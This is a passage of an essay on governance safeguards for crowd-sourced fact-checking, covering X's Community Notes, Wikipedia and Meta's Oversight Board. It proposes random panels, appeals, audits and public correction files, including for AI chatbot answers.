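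Open data lets outsiders find out when someone blocks a correction, though it does not prevent the blocking. Outsiders could rerun X's decisions with the busiest raters excluded only because they had its ratings and code. Attackers can also use the code to rehearse their attacks. Jay Baxter, one of the algorithm's developers, says in *the making of community notes* that with open data and code, designers can't naively add up votes. Random assignment would require even more openness, because outsiders could verify the draws only if the platform published whom it had asked and who had answered.

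Open records are of limited use if the people who made the disputed decision also hear complaints about it. The best-known outside reviewer is Meta's Oversight Board. In March 2026, its *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* found that notes could improve online discussion, given enough scale, speed and protection against manipulation. It warned of human rights risks in repressive countries, during some elections and in conflicts. According to Tech Policy Press, the Board also thought the design might be unsuitable as a platform's main response to misinformation.

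According to a Just Security analysis, the Board can be a meaningful check on a platform's power. But here the Board was giving policy advice on a question Meta chose, which was what to consider when deciding which countries to leave out. It was not ruling on an appeal over a particular note. An outside forum also guarantees little, since global appeals over the Croatian Wikipedia failed for years.

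Individual appeals are slow, and an outside body could hear only a few. It could learn more by having independent experts check a random sample of hidden notes. By checking 200 a month, they could estimate the share of hidden notes that were accurate, give or take about seven percentage points. This would show how many good corrections the system withholds, which ratings can't measure. The platform should not choose the experts or the sample, because either choice would let it influence the result.

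### A process for correcting AI answers

These designs could be combined to correct AI systems' answers as well as social media posts. Suppose a chatbot gives a reader the wrong year for the factory's closure. The reader flags the answer and agrees to make the exchange public so that others can check it. The company can still block the correction by never looking at the flag. A public queue with a deadline would make this visible, and answers with overdue flags could carry a "disputed" label until someone reviewed them.

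People will probably flag more answers than anyone can check. X sorts posts partly by how many people request a note and by how well each person's past requests turned out, according to Miller and colleagues. This saves effort but favours popular subjects and experienced users. Choosing some flags at random would give a newcomer's question about an obscure factory a chance of being checked.

Next, people or AI systems find evidence and draft a correction. Whoever writes the only draft decides what the judges see, so at least two unconnected operators should each write one. Li and colleagues suggest that one AI system could argue against a note while another defends it, and human raters would then decide. They also suggest grouping near-identical drafts and showing raters a small, varied selection.

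Both ideas could save raters time, but automatic screening creates another gatekeeper. X's Community Writer discards about five of every six drafts before any rater sees them. X could test whether the screening removes good corrections by sending raters a random 1% of the discarded drafts, about 2,000 a month.

Fifteen people, drawn at random from both camps, then judge the drafts. They must accept the task before learning the subject, to keep a faction from filling the seats. Experts can supply evidence but have no vote. A local historian, for example, could provide the newspaper report of the factory's closure and explain why a later article got the year wrong.

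If the panel rejects the correction, the reader can appeal to a second panel with none of the same members. The chance that a 5% faction would fill at least four seats on both is about 3 in 100,000. An outside body would hear complaints that panels can't settle, such as a company missing its deadlines or refusing to apply the panels' decisions, but it would be too slow to rule on every disputed date.

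The company also controls the last step, because it can accept a correction without changing the model. It could quickly add accepted corrections to a public file that the model searches before answering, and people could undo mistakes. Training the model on the corrections might make them work in more situations, but would be much harder to reverse. Either way, outsiders should ask the model the original question again in several wordings and publish its answers.

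Each decision about a correction matters more when the correction is reused widely. X says that notes its top AI writers write on images and videos automatically appear on posts with matching media, sometimes thousands of them. Li and colleagues propose letting people vote against a match separately from the note. A larger panel could also review corrections before they are widely reused. If the panel has 45 people and 36 must approve, a 5% faction's chance of blocking a correction falls from 0.5% to about 0.006%.

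### Would volunteers leave?

The main objection to these safeguards is that they might drive away the people who do most of the work. A regular Wikipedia editor who needs a stranger's approval to remove a bad edit loses time, and raters may not enjoy judging subjects they didn't choose. Li and colleagues raise the related worry that AI note writers could weaken human contributors' motivation and sense of ownership.

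The loss could be large. Accounts with at least 1,000 edits make 61% of all Wikipedia edits. If they made a tenth fewer, accounts with fewer than 1,000 edits would have to make about 16% more to compensate. Newcomers who stayed because of fairer treatment might eventually fill the gap, but probably not at first, and they would lack the regulars' experience.

One reply is that most of the safeguards limit people's power over others' work, not how much they can do themselves. A regular editor could still write as much as before, and Goyal and colleagues' method would give careful raters more influence. Goyal and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that a visible reputation might encourage people to rate more carefully. Another reply is that capture drives volunteers away too. Many editors left the Croatian Wikipedia because of its hostile atmosphere, but this doesn't show that milder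 gatekeeping elsewhere drives away more contributors than the remedies would.

Volunteers may also find assigned work less discouraging if it is more likely to lead to a Helpful note. Miller and colleagues estimate that 29% of ratings on the Community Writer's notes go to notes that become Helpful, compared with 17% for notes by top human writers. They think this could help keep volunteers, but have not measured whether it does. Choosing assignments only for their chance of success would bring back the bias against divisive subjects, so some assignments would still have to be difficult.

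The objection applies much less to disclosure, open data and outside audits, which require little work from volunteers. X could test the objection to assigned rating by giving some randomly chosen contributors one assigned item for every four they choose themselves, then counting how many are still rating after six months. In a separate experiment, X could send some notes to random panels and others through the present system, and have independent experts check which process hid accurate corrections more often.
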